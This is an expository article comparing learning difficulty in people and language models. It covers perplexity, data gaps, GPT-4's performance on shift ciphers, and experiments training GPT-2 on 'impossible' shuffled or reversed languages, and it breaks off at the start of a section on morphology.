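# What people and AI models find hard to learn, and what the differences reveal about learned representations

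## How to compare what people and models find hard to learn

Some things that people learn easily are hard for artificial neural networks, and vice versa. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists study these differences partly to predict where AI systems will fail, and partly because slow progress and errors are clues to what a learner has picked up. For example, a pupil who has only memorized the times table can answer the same small multiplication problems as one who knows how to multiply, but not the larger ones.

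People and models can differ widely in what they find hard. AI systems now do research mathematics. On his software blog, Willison (2026) quoted a researcher who had worked for weeks on an open problem when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. Yet when Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, gave children's tasks to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, the models did little better than chance at telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. The models may lack a sense of space that schoolchildren have. But their training data also included an enormous amount of mathematics and may have included few labelled examples of rotated shapes, so the contrast could be due to practice.

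### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are often whole words but may be parts of words or groups of digits. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a good model given the text "I wrote a" assigns a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle".

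The network starts with random weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A training program shows it a passage, compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable given the same passage. Internet text contains summaries, sums and translations, so a network that gets good at predicting it also learns something about summarizing, adding and translating. Companies usually then train the model further on a smaller, selected dataset, which is called fine-tuning. A finished model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

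Researchers score the predictions by surprise. If a model gave a token probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. Perplexity is two to the power of the average surprise per token, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as for guessing uniformly at random among four tokens each time. Perplexity also depends on how the text is split into tokens, so perplexities from models with different vocabularies cannot be compared directly.

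Each token produces a pattern of activity inside the network. A pattern that encodes something, such as the size of a number or whether a noun is plural, is a representation. A concept is a representation that the learner uses to sort, infer and generalize across new cases. A network could encode the angle of a shape and still not use it to answer a question that depends on the angle. Difficulty is at best indirect evidence of concepts, and it helps to define difficulty strictly.

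### Difficulty, performance and rank

Learning difficulty is the amount of data or practice, counted in examples, that a learner needs to first reach a given score on a task. Final performance is the learner's score at the end of learning, regardless of how many examples it took. Two pupils can both end with full marks even if one needed ten examples and the other needed a thousand. Which of two tasks is harder can also depend on the chosen score. If a learner improves quickly on one task and then stalls, but improves slowly and steadily on another, the first task can be easier to learn to 60% correct and harder to learn to 95%.

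Outsiders can rarely measure how hard something was for a commercial model to learn, because they only have access to the finished model. Instead, they use its accuracy as indirect evidence. But accuracy can overstate or understate what a model has learned. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares this to a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer a test about false beliefs in the required format, but may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to the alternative answers. The same work points out that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while the model gets the question without preparation.

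Raw scores from such different learners are hard to set side by side. Rankings are easier. A difficulty profile is the ranking of a set of tasks from easiest to hardest for one kind of learner, and a rank correlation measures how far two profiles agree. Here are five tasks with invented ranks, 1 being the easiest:

| Task | Person | Model | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a pictured object | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
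| Matching a rotated shape | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Adding two three-digit numbers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoding a simple cipher | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Translating a page into French | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Spearman's rank correlation, for n tasks without ties, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = −0.3, a mild disagreement. Removing just the translation task and reranking the other four changes the sign, giving ρ = +0.4. Five tasks can be ordered in 120 ways, and only five of those orders give a ρ of 0.9 or more against a fixed ranking, so with so few tasks anything below 0.9 could easily be due to chance.

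The measure ignores the overall level of difficulty. If a model needed a thousand times as many examples as a person on every task, ρ would still be 1. This helps when comparing learners with very unequal amounts of experience, but ρ also counts a near tie between neighbouring tasks the same as an enormous gap.

People do not agree perfectly with each other either, which sets a ceiling. Tan and colleagues estimated it by splitting their human participants into random halves, over and over, and correlating the halves' accuracies across the six tasks. Larger models came closer to the children's pattern, but even the commercial ones stayed significantly below the ceiling. (The paper's word for such a match is "alignment". "Agreement" is safer, since in AI safety alignment means that a system has the goals and values its makers or users intend.)

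Rank correlation can also show which of two explanations fits the results better. When McCoy and colleagues had models count the words in a list, they tested whether accuracy tracked the size of the correct count or how often that number appears in ordinary text. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, the strength of the correlation was 0.84 for frequency and 0.70 for size. Whether the answer was a common number such as 30 or a less common one such as 29 mattered more than the length of the list, though a person would expect long lists to be hard.

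### The data gap

Frequency matters so much here because people and models have had such different amounts of practice. Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, and at most roughly 30 to 40 million by age three. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists training sets of 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Llama's total is nearly 400,000 times the upper bound for a three-year-old. Tokens are on average shorter than words, so the ratio in words is a little lower, but it has the same order of magnitude.

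Even adults have encountered far fewer words than large language models are trained on. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a 20-year-old who reads a lot has encountered up to about 400 million words, and someone who is exposed to little language and doesn't read, about 30 million. A person would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate, according to *Brains over Bots* from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics.

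Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks*, take the gap as evidence about inductive bias, whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. They imagine telling a learner that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asking for another valid string. A learner who thinks of the number line might offer "3,4 -> 5", while one who looks for matching characters might offer "3,4 -> 3". The example is consistent with both answers, and a learner with the right preference needs fewer examples to find the right rule. On this view, models need trillions of words because they lack the preferences people have.

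That argument depends on word count being a good measure of experience. Frank (2023) suggests three other factors that might explain the gap: children are born with brains shaped by evolution, they see and touch what words refer to, and much of the speech they hear comes from people who respond to them. Frank adds that part of the gap may come from how the two are tested, since researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of support and give models complex ones.

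### Controlling for data

A data-matched comparison either holds the amount of training data equal or measures and removes its effect. Researchers have several ways to do this, but each leaves something out.

The most direct method is to train a network from scratch, starting with random weights, so that everything it learns comes from a corpus the researcher has chosen. Frank trained copies of GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, on 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' word learning did not speed up as children's does. The method is strongest when it compares models trained on different corpora, rather than models with children. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on 88 billion tokens of text limited to the American elementary-school curriculum, and a control set on the same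 quantity of unfiltered text. Both sets used the same architecture and training recipe, so any difference between them comes from the content. When a model is compared with a child, matching the number of words does not control for evolution, sight, touch or social contact. Frank's models also went through the same text twenty times, which no child does. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining can give a network quite different inductive biases from those it has at the start, so the findings may not carry over to commercial systems.

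Another approach is to give people and models a task that is new to both, though newness is hard to guarantee. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) draws miniature artificial languages at random, but there are only 78,786 of the size it uses, too few to prove that most of them are absent from the training data. *Rashid* (2026) enciphers real languages, then checks whether the model can identify them. The model consistently guessed English when shown enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, though it often recognized Polish. Even when a task is new to both, people and models have different past experience, and the format may suit one better. *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025), from the University of Amsterdam, tested children aged 7 to 9, adults and four leading models on analogy puzzles. It used text partly because models at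 the time had trouble with pictures, but the children still beat the models easily.

A third design compares the order in which each learner masters a set of items, so the total amount of data doesn't enter the comparison. For models, researchers save copies of the network during training and test each copy. Frank fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's surprisal across these copies, and the midpoint of such a curve marks when the model learned the word. The mix of data can still affect the order. A model may learn a word early because it is common in the training corpus, while a child who seldom hears it may learn it late.

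Finally, researchers can count how often a task appears in a model's training text and check whether accuracy tracks that count. Companies seldom publish the text, so researchers usually have to count in a public substitute. They have no comparable count of how often a person has encountered a task over a lifetime.

### The cipher study

McCoy and colleagues used counts of this kind to show how much a task's frequency can affect how difficult it appears. Their clearest case is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that these ciphers separate a task's complexity from how common it is, two things that usually go together. People often use a shift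 of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers in internet forums. A shift of 12 takes no more skill to undo, but is over 100 times rarer online.

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large public sample of web text. For every other shift, its accuracy was below 3%. Anyone who saw a person decode a shift of 13 would assume that the person could also decode a shift of 12.

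GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the content of the message. It decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones, though the rule is the same for both. The likely sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", came from news articles. To make the unlikely ones, the team swapped in improbable words and shuffled the result, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?".

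Bayes' rule explains why a model decoding a cipher favours probable text. The probability of an output given the input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every output except the right one, and the second would not matter. Because its learning is imperfect, the first factor is above zero for several outputs, and the second favours whichever reads most like ordinary text. So GPT-4 wrote "their names were changed" when the correct answer was "their names were chanted", and once answered a rot-10 message with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

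The study by McCoy and colleagues gives strong evidence about GPT-4, but it had no human participants, so its evidence about how GPT-4 differs from people is only suggestive. They suspected that people would be less sensitive to frequency, but noted that people also do better on practised tasks and read probable sentences more easily.

The result is also dated. The GPT-4 version tested is from June 2023, and later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the work with o1, OpenAI's first model of this type. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Unlike GPT-4, o1 did as well on rot-12 as on rot-13 when the messages were likely, and did worse on rot-12 only when they were harder. When forming acronyms, o1 scored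 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, a much rarer exercise, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters, so the difference in difficulty showed up in token use rather than accuracy.

By April 2026, chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek had read a rot-13 message and replied correctly after 7 and 21 seconds of reasoning, respectively, in an informal trial by Invent with Python (2026). Rot-13 is the most common shift, so the trial doesn't show whether the models can decode rare ones. A model that can run code can undo any shift with a few lines of Python.

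### Four causes of a mismatch

The cipher results point to data coverage, meaning how much of a task, or something close to it, appears in the training text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, coverage limited the gains from other changes. Larger models, further training and examples in the prompt all improved performance on material within the school curriculum, but not meaningfully on material beyond it.

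Input format can create a mismatch between what people and models find hard, even when the training data covers a task well. People see letters and digits, but models receive tokens, which may split the text at awkward points. This explanation is easy to overuse. McCoy and colleagues gave their models a spelling test and found that they knew the letters in their tokens well, so tokenization alone does not explain their failures on ciphers.

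The order in which a model must compute can also make a task hard. A language model writes from left to right and fixes each token before it produces the next. This causes difficulty when the start of an answer depends on its end, as in a long sum where a carry travels up from the last digit. People adding on paper avoid this by starting at the right. A model can get round the problem by writing out intermediate steps first, which is one reason reasoning models do better on such tasks.

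Inductive bias is the most interesting of the causes and the hardest to establish. One way to look for it is to remove the evidence and see what preference remains. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks two small models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, which shift produced a string of random letters. All 26 answers are equally good, so a steady preference for one must come from the model, though not necessarily from its design. A preference for 13 could come from internet forums in the training data. Testing this would require training the same network on text without those forums.

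The causes also occur together. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models did badly on the Bacon cipher, which is easy for a person with the key. The cipher is rare in training text, and it turns a message into almost eight times as many tokens. Either fact might explain the failure, even if the model generalizes the same way a person does.

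## Languages that people are thought unable to learn

One way to equalize practice is to invent a language and train a network on nothing else. Linguists have done this to test a claim by Noam Chomsky. He holds that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of inductive biases that limits which languages they can acquire and lets them acquire those quickly. An impossible language is an invented one whose rules fall outside those limits. In a 2023 essay for the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) quote this passage and agree with it in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*.

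The claim is that impossible languages are much harder than possible ones for people to learn, but equally hard for models. If so, a model's command of English is poor evidence about how children learn English, because the same network would have learned a language no child could learn just as well. Conversely, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, point out that if impossible languages were also harder for networks with no built-in grammar, there would be less reason to think that people need strong inborn biases.

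When the essay appeared, there was little evidence either way. According to *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024), Chomsky and those who agreed with him cited a single experiment. In it, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020) trained recurrent networks, an older design, on unnatural versions of English, such as one with reversed sentences. The networks still learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects with high accuracy.

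### Building an impossible language

Linguists have no agreed test for whether a language is impossible, but the clearest candidates have rules that count words. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, explains why with English questions. English speakers turn a statement like "The dog will bark" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, however many words come before it. A rule that moved the third word would also produce "Will the dog bark?", but it would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" instead of "Will the dog in the corner bark?". To find the right verb, speakers have to group words into phrases, which linguists call constituents. Hunter writes that rules about constituents are everywhere in human languages, while a rule that works only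 by counting is unheard of.

Kallini and colleagues made their impossible languages by running English sentences through a program. The table shows what happens to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2's tokenizer splits the last word into "books", "he" and "lf", so the sentence has nine tokens, including the full stop.

| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
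| Deterministic shuffle | One fixed order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | A fixed reordering within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Partial reverse | A marker R at a random point, then the remaining tokens backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
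| Full reverse | The whole sentence backwards, including the marker | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Token hop | The verb's ending becomes a marker, S or P, four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word hop | The same marker, four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The control for the shuffles is plain English. For the reversals, it is English with the marker R but no reversal, and for the hops, it is English with the marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." The last two controls need markers because adding a marker changes perplexity by itself.

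### GPT-2 on altered English

Kallini and colleagues trained five GPT-2 networks from scratch on each language, with different random starting weights. The underlying text was BabyLM, an English corpus of about 100 million words that approximates the language available to a child. They measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences at intervals during training.

The perplexity curves separated after about 500 training steps. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, lower for the deterministic shuffles, and lower still for the local shuffles, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Plain English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the hop languages barely differed from theirs.

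The random shuffle is the weakest evidence here. A language with no word order is less predictable, so even a perfect learner would have a higher perplexity on it than on English. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) warns that ignoring this can lead to wrong conclusions. The deterministic shuffle avoids the problem because anyone who knows the rule can recover the English sentence. A perfect learner's perplexity would be no higher than on English, so any gap is due to the learner.

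Perplexity averages over every token, but a hop language changes only the position of a marker, so Kallini and colleagues also measured how well GPT-2 predicted the markers alone. It predicted them best when they came directly after the verb, less well when they came four tokens later, and worst when they came four words later. It still learned roughly where the marker belongs in all three languages, including the two that require counting.

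In their last experiment, they gave a trained network the start of a sentence with a singular subject, then overwrote part of its internal activity with activity from the same sentence with a plural subject. If the network now predicted a plural marker, the overwritten part must have carried the subject's number. In all three hop languages, the early layers carried the number at the subject's position, and later layers carried it at the last position before the marker. The control network reached nearly 100% on this test by about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others, but all three networks learned the same solution. So a network can take longer to learn a rule without forming a different kind of representation.

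### Twelve languages, then nine

Because English might be a special case, *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in 12 languages from four families. The texts were translations of one another, about 10 million words long in English, so every network received the same content, and all the changes made to them were reversible. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions each time the networks were tested. The exception was Italian, where swapping every pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than the real version, but the difference was well within chance. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the gaps between real and altered versions faded as training went on.

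The separation failed when Yang and colleagues pooled the languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. Real languages differ in how hard they are for a model, and those differences can be larger than the difficulty that a mild shuffle adds.

Ziv and colleagues then got a much more negative result. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. This gave 54 pairs of learning curves, each comparing a real language with an altered version. The real language had the lower average perplexity in 28 pairs, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Many of the paired curves were almost identical.

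The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. A count of wins gives a near tie the same weight as a large gap, and several of Ziv and colleagues' changes were mild. The real language won in only two of nine cases against a version that swapped the first and third words of each sentence. It also won in only two of nine against full reversal, which Kallini and colleagues had already found had little effect on GPT-2's learning. But when both teams swapped neighbouring tokens throughout the sentence, the real language won in 11 of 12 cases for Yang and colleagues and in eight of nine for Ziv and colleagues.

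Ziv and colleagues also split text at spaces, so their shuffles moved whole words, whereas the other teams' shuffles could scatter the pieces of a word such as "bookshelf". Some of the difficulty in the earlier experiments may have come from broken words rather than broken grammar. Their training settings differed too. Ziv and colleagues accept that this could have affected the learning curves, but add that small changes in settings should not overturn the result if the method is a sound test of what is easy for a network to learn. This criticism is fair for the small gaps, but less so for the large gaps with deterministic shuffles.

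### Word orders that are merely unlikely

Shuffled English is unlike anything people speak, so a network could find it hard to learn without a finer preference for human languages. A more demanding test uses word orders that are conceivable but rare or absent in human languages. English tends to put the main word of a phrase first, so verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns. Japanese does the reverse. Languages are usually fairly consistent about this, and people may find consistent orders easier to learn.

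Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, trained models on versions of English and Japanese with subtly implausible word orders. The models found these languages harder in the sense that they needed more training, but they eventually reached similar performance on some measures. However, Bowers and Mitchell quote a warning from an earlier version of the paper that errors introduced when rewriting the corpus sentences might explain some or all of the slower learning.

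Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on noun phrases. Some orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun do not occur in any known language, a pattern that the linguist Joseph Greenberg described in the 1960s. Perplexity did not separate the orders that occur from those that don't, and was even lower for some of the missing ones. On a separate test of generalization, GPT-2 did better with the orders that occur. Low perplexity may only mean that a fixed order is easy to predict, so it is a poor guide to whether the learner can extend the pattern to new cases.

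### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues proposed that information locality explains their ranking. This is the tendency in human languages for words that help predict one another to be close together. In the example sentence, "messy" is next to the noun it describes. The deterministic shuffle separates such words, while full reversal keeps adjacent words adjacent.

Someya and colleagues turned the idea into a number. Their m-local entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token for a reader who can see only the m − 1 tokens before it:

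H(next token | previous m − 1 tokens)

The 4-local entropy of a text measures how hard it is to predict each token from the three before it. Researchers made 124 versions of a newspaper corpus of about 5 million tokens, using only reversible changes that kept sentence lengths the same. All versions were therefore equally predictable from the whole preceding context and differed only in how predictable each token was from its nearest neighbours. The 4-local entropy was 2.92 for the original, 2.98 for reversed text and 4.60 for the deterministic shuffle. Networks trained from scratch did worse on versions with higher 4-local entropy, which accounted for about 92% of the variation in their test scores. The same tendency appeared in 225 artificial languages generated by random finite-state machines, so it does not depend on English.

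This explains most of the ranking without reference to grammar. It also predicts that a network can easily learn a language that breaks the rules of universal grammar, provided the language keeps related words together, and full reversal fits this prediction.

The cause of the bias is less clear. People's memory of earlier words fades, which could explain why they find nearby connections easier. But a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly all current language models, has direct access to every token in its input. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested the bias with k-antilocal languages, in which no run of k or fewer neighbouring symbols carries any information about the next symbol.

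Interleaving three independent streams of symbols, A, B and C, each with its own internal pattern, produces such a language: A₁ B₁ C₁ A₂ B₂ C₂, and so on. The best clue to A₂ is A₁, three places back, and the two symbols in between don't help predict it. This language is 2-antilocal, and adding more streams gives a higher k. The control language contains the same streams placed one after another, so the best clue to a symbol is the one right before it.

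McInnerney and colleagues trained GPT-2 on such languages for every k from 1 to 8, with about 100 million tokens in each corpus. The networks came within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but they took longer on the antilocal ones, and the delay generally grew with k. Kallini's and Someya's teams, by contrast, had found worse final scores as well as slower learning. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from those teams' use of natural text, which contains many more short connections than long ones and so gives networks less practice with the long ones.

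They also trained a masked model, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides. It learned the antilocal languages as easily as the controls. The locality bias may therefore come from predicting text in order, which people also have to do when they listen. This explanation is tentative because the masked model differed from GPT-2 in other ways, including how it encodes positions. The languages were also very simple, with just six symbols.

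### Two objections

Hunter argues that the most interesting of Kallini and colleagues' comparisons has a confound. In the word-hop language, the marker comes four words after the verb, and in the control it comes directly after, so the two differ in distance as well as in counting. Linguists claim that, for people, a long-distance rule is natural if it depends on constituents and unnatural if it depends on counting. A fair test would put the marker at a distance in both languages. In Hunter's example, the constituent rule places it at the end of the verb's object, giving "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", while the counting rule gives "He clean the bookshelf with glee S".

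The work on locality strengthens this objection. If distance alone slows GPT-2 down, then the word-hop result could be due entirely to distance rather than counting. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, do not contest the point. They welcome Hunter's pairs as candidates for new experiments and ask which kinds of model would show the asymmetry, a question the original experiment leaves open.

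Bowers and Mitchell object to the languages that were hardest to learn. The random shuffle contains no order to learn. The deterministic shuffle has a different order for every sentence length, so the network must in effect learn many languages at once, which should be harder than learning one. Yang and colleagues add that a model reading from left to right can't know in advance how long the sentence will be, and the length determines the order. Bowers and Mitchell conclude that the hard languages are merely random or complex. They argue that the languages that matter are the ones networks learned almost as easily as English, and that a few such successes are enough to show that language models are not adequate models of human language learning.

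In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply that this misdescribes the results. They note that in the Kallini study, which they co-wrote, every altered version of English was harder to learn than English, not just the two extreme ones. They also reject the standard, because a network that can learn some impossible languages may still have biases that suit human language, and those biases are worth studying. Kallini and Potts likewise treat models as research tools. They propose to train models on possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the differences, and then change the models' design to see whether the match with human language improves. For example, they suggest limiting a model's memory for earlier words, which might strengthen its locality bias.

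GPT-2 does not learn all impossible languages with equal facility, so the evidence is against Chomsky's claim as he worded it. The complexity argument also has trouble explaining the swapped pairs, because that rule is short, the same for every sentence length and easy to undo, yet it made nearly every language harder to learn. But the bias this rule reveals concerns distance, while Chomsky's theory is about a difference between counting and constituents. Nobody in this dispute has yet shown that a network finds counting harder than constituents when distance is equal.

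### Larger models

All these experiments used small networks. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, extended them to models with up to 14 billion parameters, or weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 small. They concluded that larger models learn impossible languages about as well as possible ones, as long as the altered text still determines the original meaning. These are their perplexities for plain English and the deterministic shuffle, with the gap converted to bits:

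| Model | English | Shuffled | Gap | Gap in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 23.24 | 36.79 | 58.3% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.58 | 6.38 | 39.3% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.40 | 6.01 | 36.6% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2.71 | 3.30 | 21.8% | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.49 | 3.05 | 22.5% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.47 | 2.89 | 17.0% | 0.23 |

The extra surprise per token caused by the shuffle is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities. It is log₂(36.79 / 23.24) ≈ 0.66 bits for GPT-2 and log₂(6.01 / 4.40) ≈ 0.45 bits for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, about a third less.

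In percentage terms, however, the shuffle raised Llama's surprisal more than GPT-2's. It added about 21% to Llama's average of 2.14 bits per token on plain English, and about 15% to GPT-2's average of 4.54. The three model families also split text into different tokens, so comparisons between them are rough on any measure.

A more serious problem is that the models differed in prior training as well as size. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama and Qwen models, which had already trained on about 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens respectively. A network that starts from random weights has to learn the vocabulary, subject matter and word order of shuffled English from shuffled text. Llama had already learned most of that from ordinary text, so it mainly had to learn the shuffle. A comparable human case would be an English-speaking adult learning a word game, rather than a child whose parents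 speak only shuffled English.

Pretraining also distorts the comparison in the other direction. It favours plain English, the control condition, because the model has already trained on trillions of tokens of it. Some of the test sentences may also have been in the pretraining data, since BabyLM draws on public material such as film subtitles, Project Gutenberg books and Simple English Wikipedia. We cannot tell from the numbers how far these effects cancel out.

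The Qwen models give a partial check on the effect of size, because all of them were trained on the same amount of text. Their gap did not shrink between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and fell only at 14 billion. The smallest Qwen, about four times the size of GPT-2, had a gap less than half as large. This suggests that pretraining narrowed the gap more than size did. Separating the two effects would require training large networks from scratch on shuffled text.

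Jia and colleagues' results for GPT-2 also show how unstable the small differences are. Their model's perplexity on the word-hop language was 32.9% above the control, and it did better on full than on partial reversal. Kallini and colleagues had found hardly any difference on word-hop and the opposite order for the reversals, using nominally the same languages and network design.

### How people do on impossible rules

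Researchers in this dispute assume that people find these languages very hard or impossible to learn, but they have little direct evidence for it. Kallini and Potts note that raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical. Experiments with adults are short, and the participants already speak at least one language. Known languages lack counting rules, which is indirect evidence, but migration, contact between peoples and the needs of communication also shape which languages exist.

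*Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (Musso, Moro and colleagues, 2003) reports the most cited experiment. German speakers learned real rules of Italian or Japanese, as well as made-up rules that used the same words but broke the principles of universal grammar. Some of the made-up rules involved counting word positions, for example to mark negation. Activity in Broca's area, a frontal lobe region important for grammar, increased as participants learned the real rules but not the made-up ones.

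Sources disagree on how well the participants learned. *Artificial grammar learning*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, presents the study as showing that people could learn the natural rules but not the others. Futrell and Mahowald write that participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. The study's own abstract reports a difference in brain activity but no failure to learn.

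If Futrell and Mahowald are right, these adults did not need more practice to learn the impossible rules. But Hunter argues that a person may solve a simple artificial task with some other mental faculty, much as one would solve a puzzle, so success in the laboratory doesn't show that the rule could be part of a native language. On that view, impossibility is about which mental system does the learning, and learning curves alone can't measure that for people or for models. There is little evidence about what happens inside either people or networks, but so far it points in opposite directions. Musso and colleagues' participants apparently learned both kinds of rule equally well with different brain activity, while Kallini and colleagues' networks learned them at different speeds with the same internal solution. This contrast is only suggestive, because brain scans and interventions on a network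 measure very different things.

The other main study, *Learning the impossible* (Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla, 1993), tried to separate the mental systems by teaching languages to a man in whom they were unequal. Christopher, aged 31, could not look after himself but could read and translate some 16 languages. He scored between 40 and 75 on tests of non-verbal intelligence and in the normal range on verbal tests. The team taught him Berber, a North African language, and Epun, which they had invented. They taught Epun's ordinary constructions first, then its impossible ones. It formed negative sentences with no word for "not", marked the past tense by changing the word order, and had a rule for emphasis that depended on counting words.

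Smith and colleagues predicted that Christopher would learn Berber but struggle with the impossible parts of Epun, because he could rely only on his gift for language. They expected four controls with normal general intelligence to work out the rules by reasoning. The results, which the team described as complex, only partly matched these predictions, and the team found the controls' performance hard to explain. Christopher generalized one supposedly impossible rule, for verb agreement, and they attributed this to general reasoning rather than his language faculty. They may be right, but the explanation is hard to test because it could account for either success or failure, and one exceptional man and four controls are too few to settle the question.

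So nobody can compare how hard each language is for GPT-2 with how hard it is for people. A child might find full reversal as hard as a deterministic shuffle, or much easier. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) call Kallini and colleagues' scale of impossibility arbitrary because it gives no reason why one language should be more impossible than another, such as the number of rules it breaks.

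If adults can learn a counting rule in a laboratory, it is also unclear why no language has one. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) looked for an answer by testing what models can do with an impossible language after learning it. They trained GPT-2-style networks on altered versions of English, then tested how well the networks judged grammar and wrote sentences. For grammar they used *BLiMP* (2019), which has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and the other containing an error, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A network passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Scores fell only gradually as the languages became less natural, in line with the languages' information locality. The networks did much worse at writing, producing far fewer good long sentences than networks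 trained on English.

Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages may be missing because speakers could not produce them well enough to pass them on. Hunter rejects this kind of explanation for languages with counting rules. He holds that these languages are missing because no child would develop one, not because they died out over generations. The two views could be tested on adults who have learned a counting rule. If the difficulty lies in production, they should recognize violations in sentences they read but make mistakes in long sentences they compose.

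## Real languages with simple and complex grammar

Nobody can raise a child on an impossible language, but children already grow up with very different grammars. The English noun "book" has two forms, "book" and "books". Its Turkish counterpart has at least 12, according to *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018).

Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of a word morphemes. "Books" has two, "book" and "-s". Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, tend to join morphemes that have one meaning each, so a Turkish noun takes one ending for the plural and another to mark it as the object of a verb. Fusional languages, such as English and Greek, tend to combine several meanings in one morpheme. The "-s" in "walks" marks the present tense, the third person and the singular. Most languages mix the two methods to some degree.

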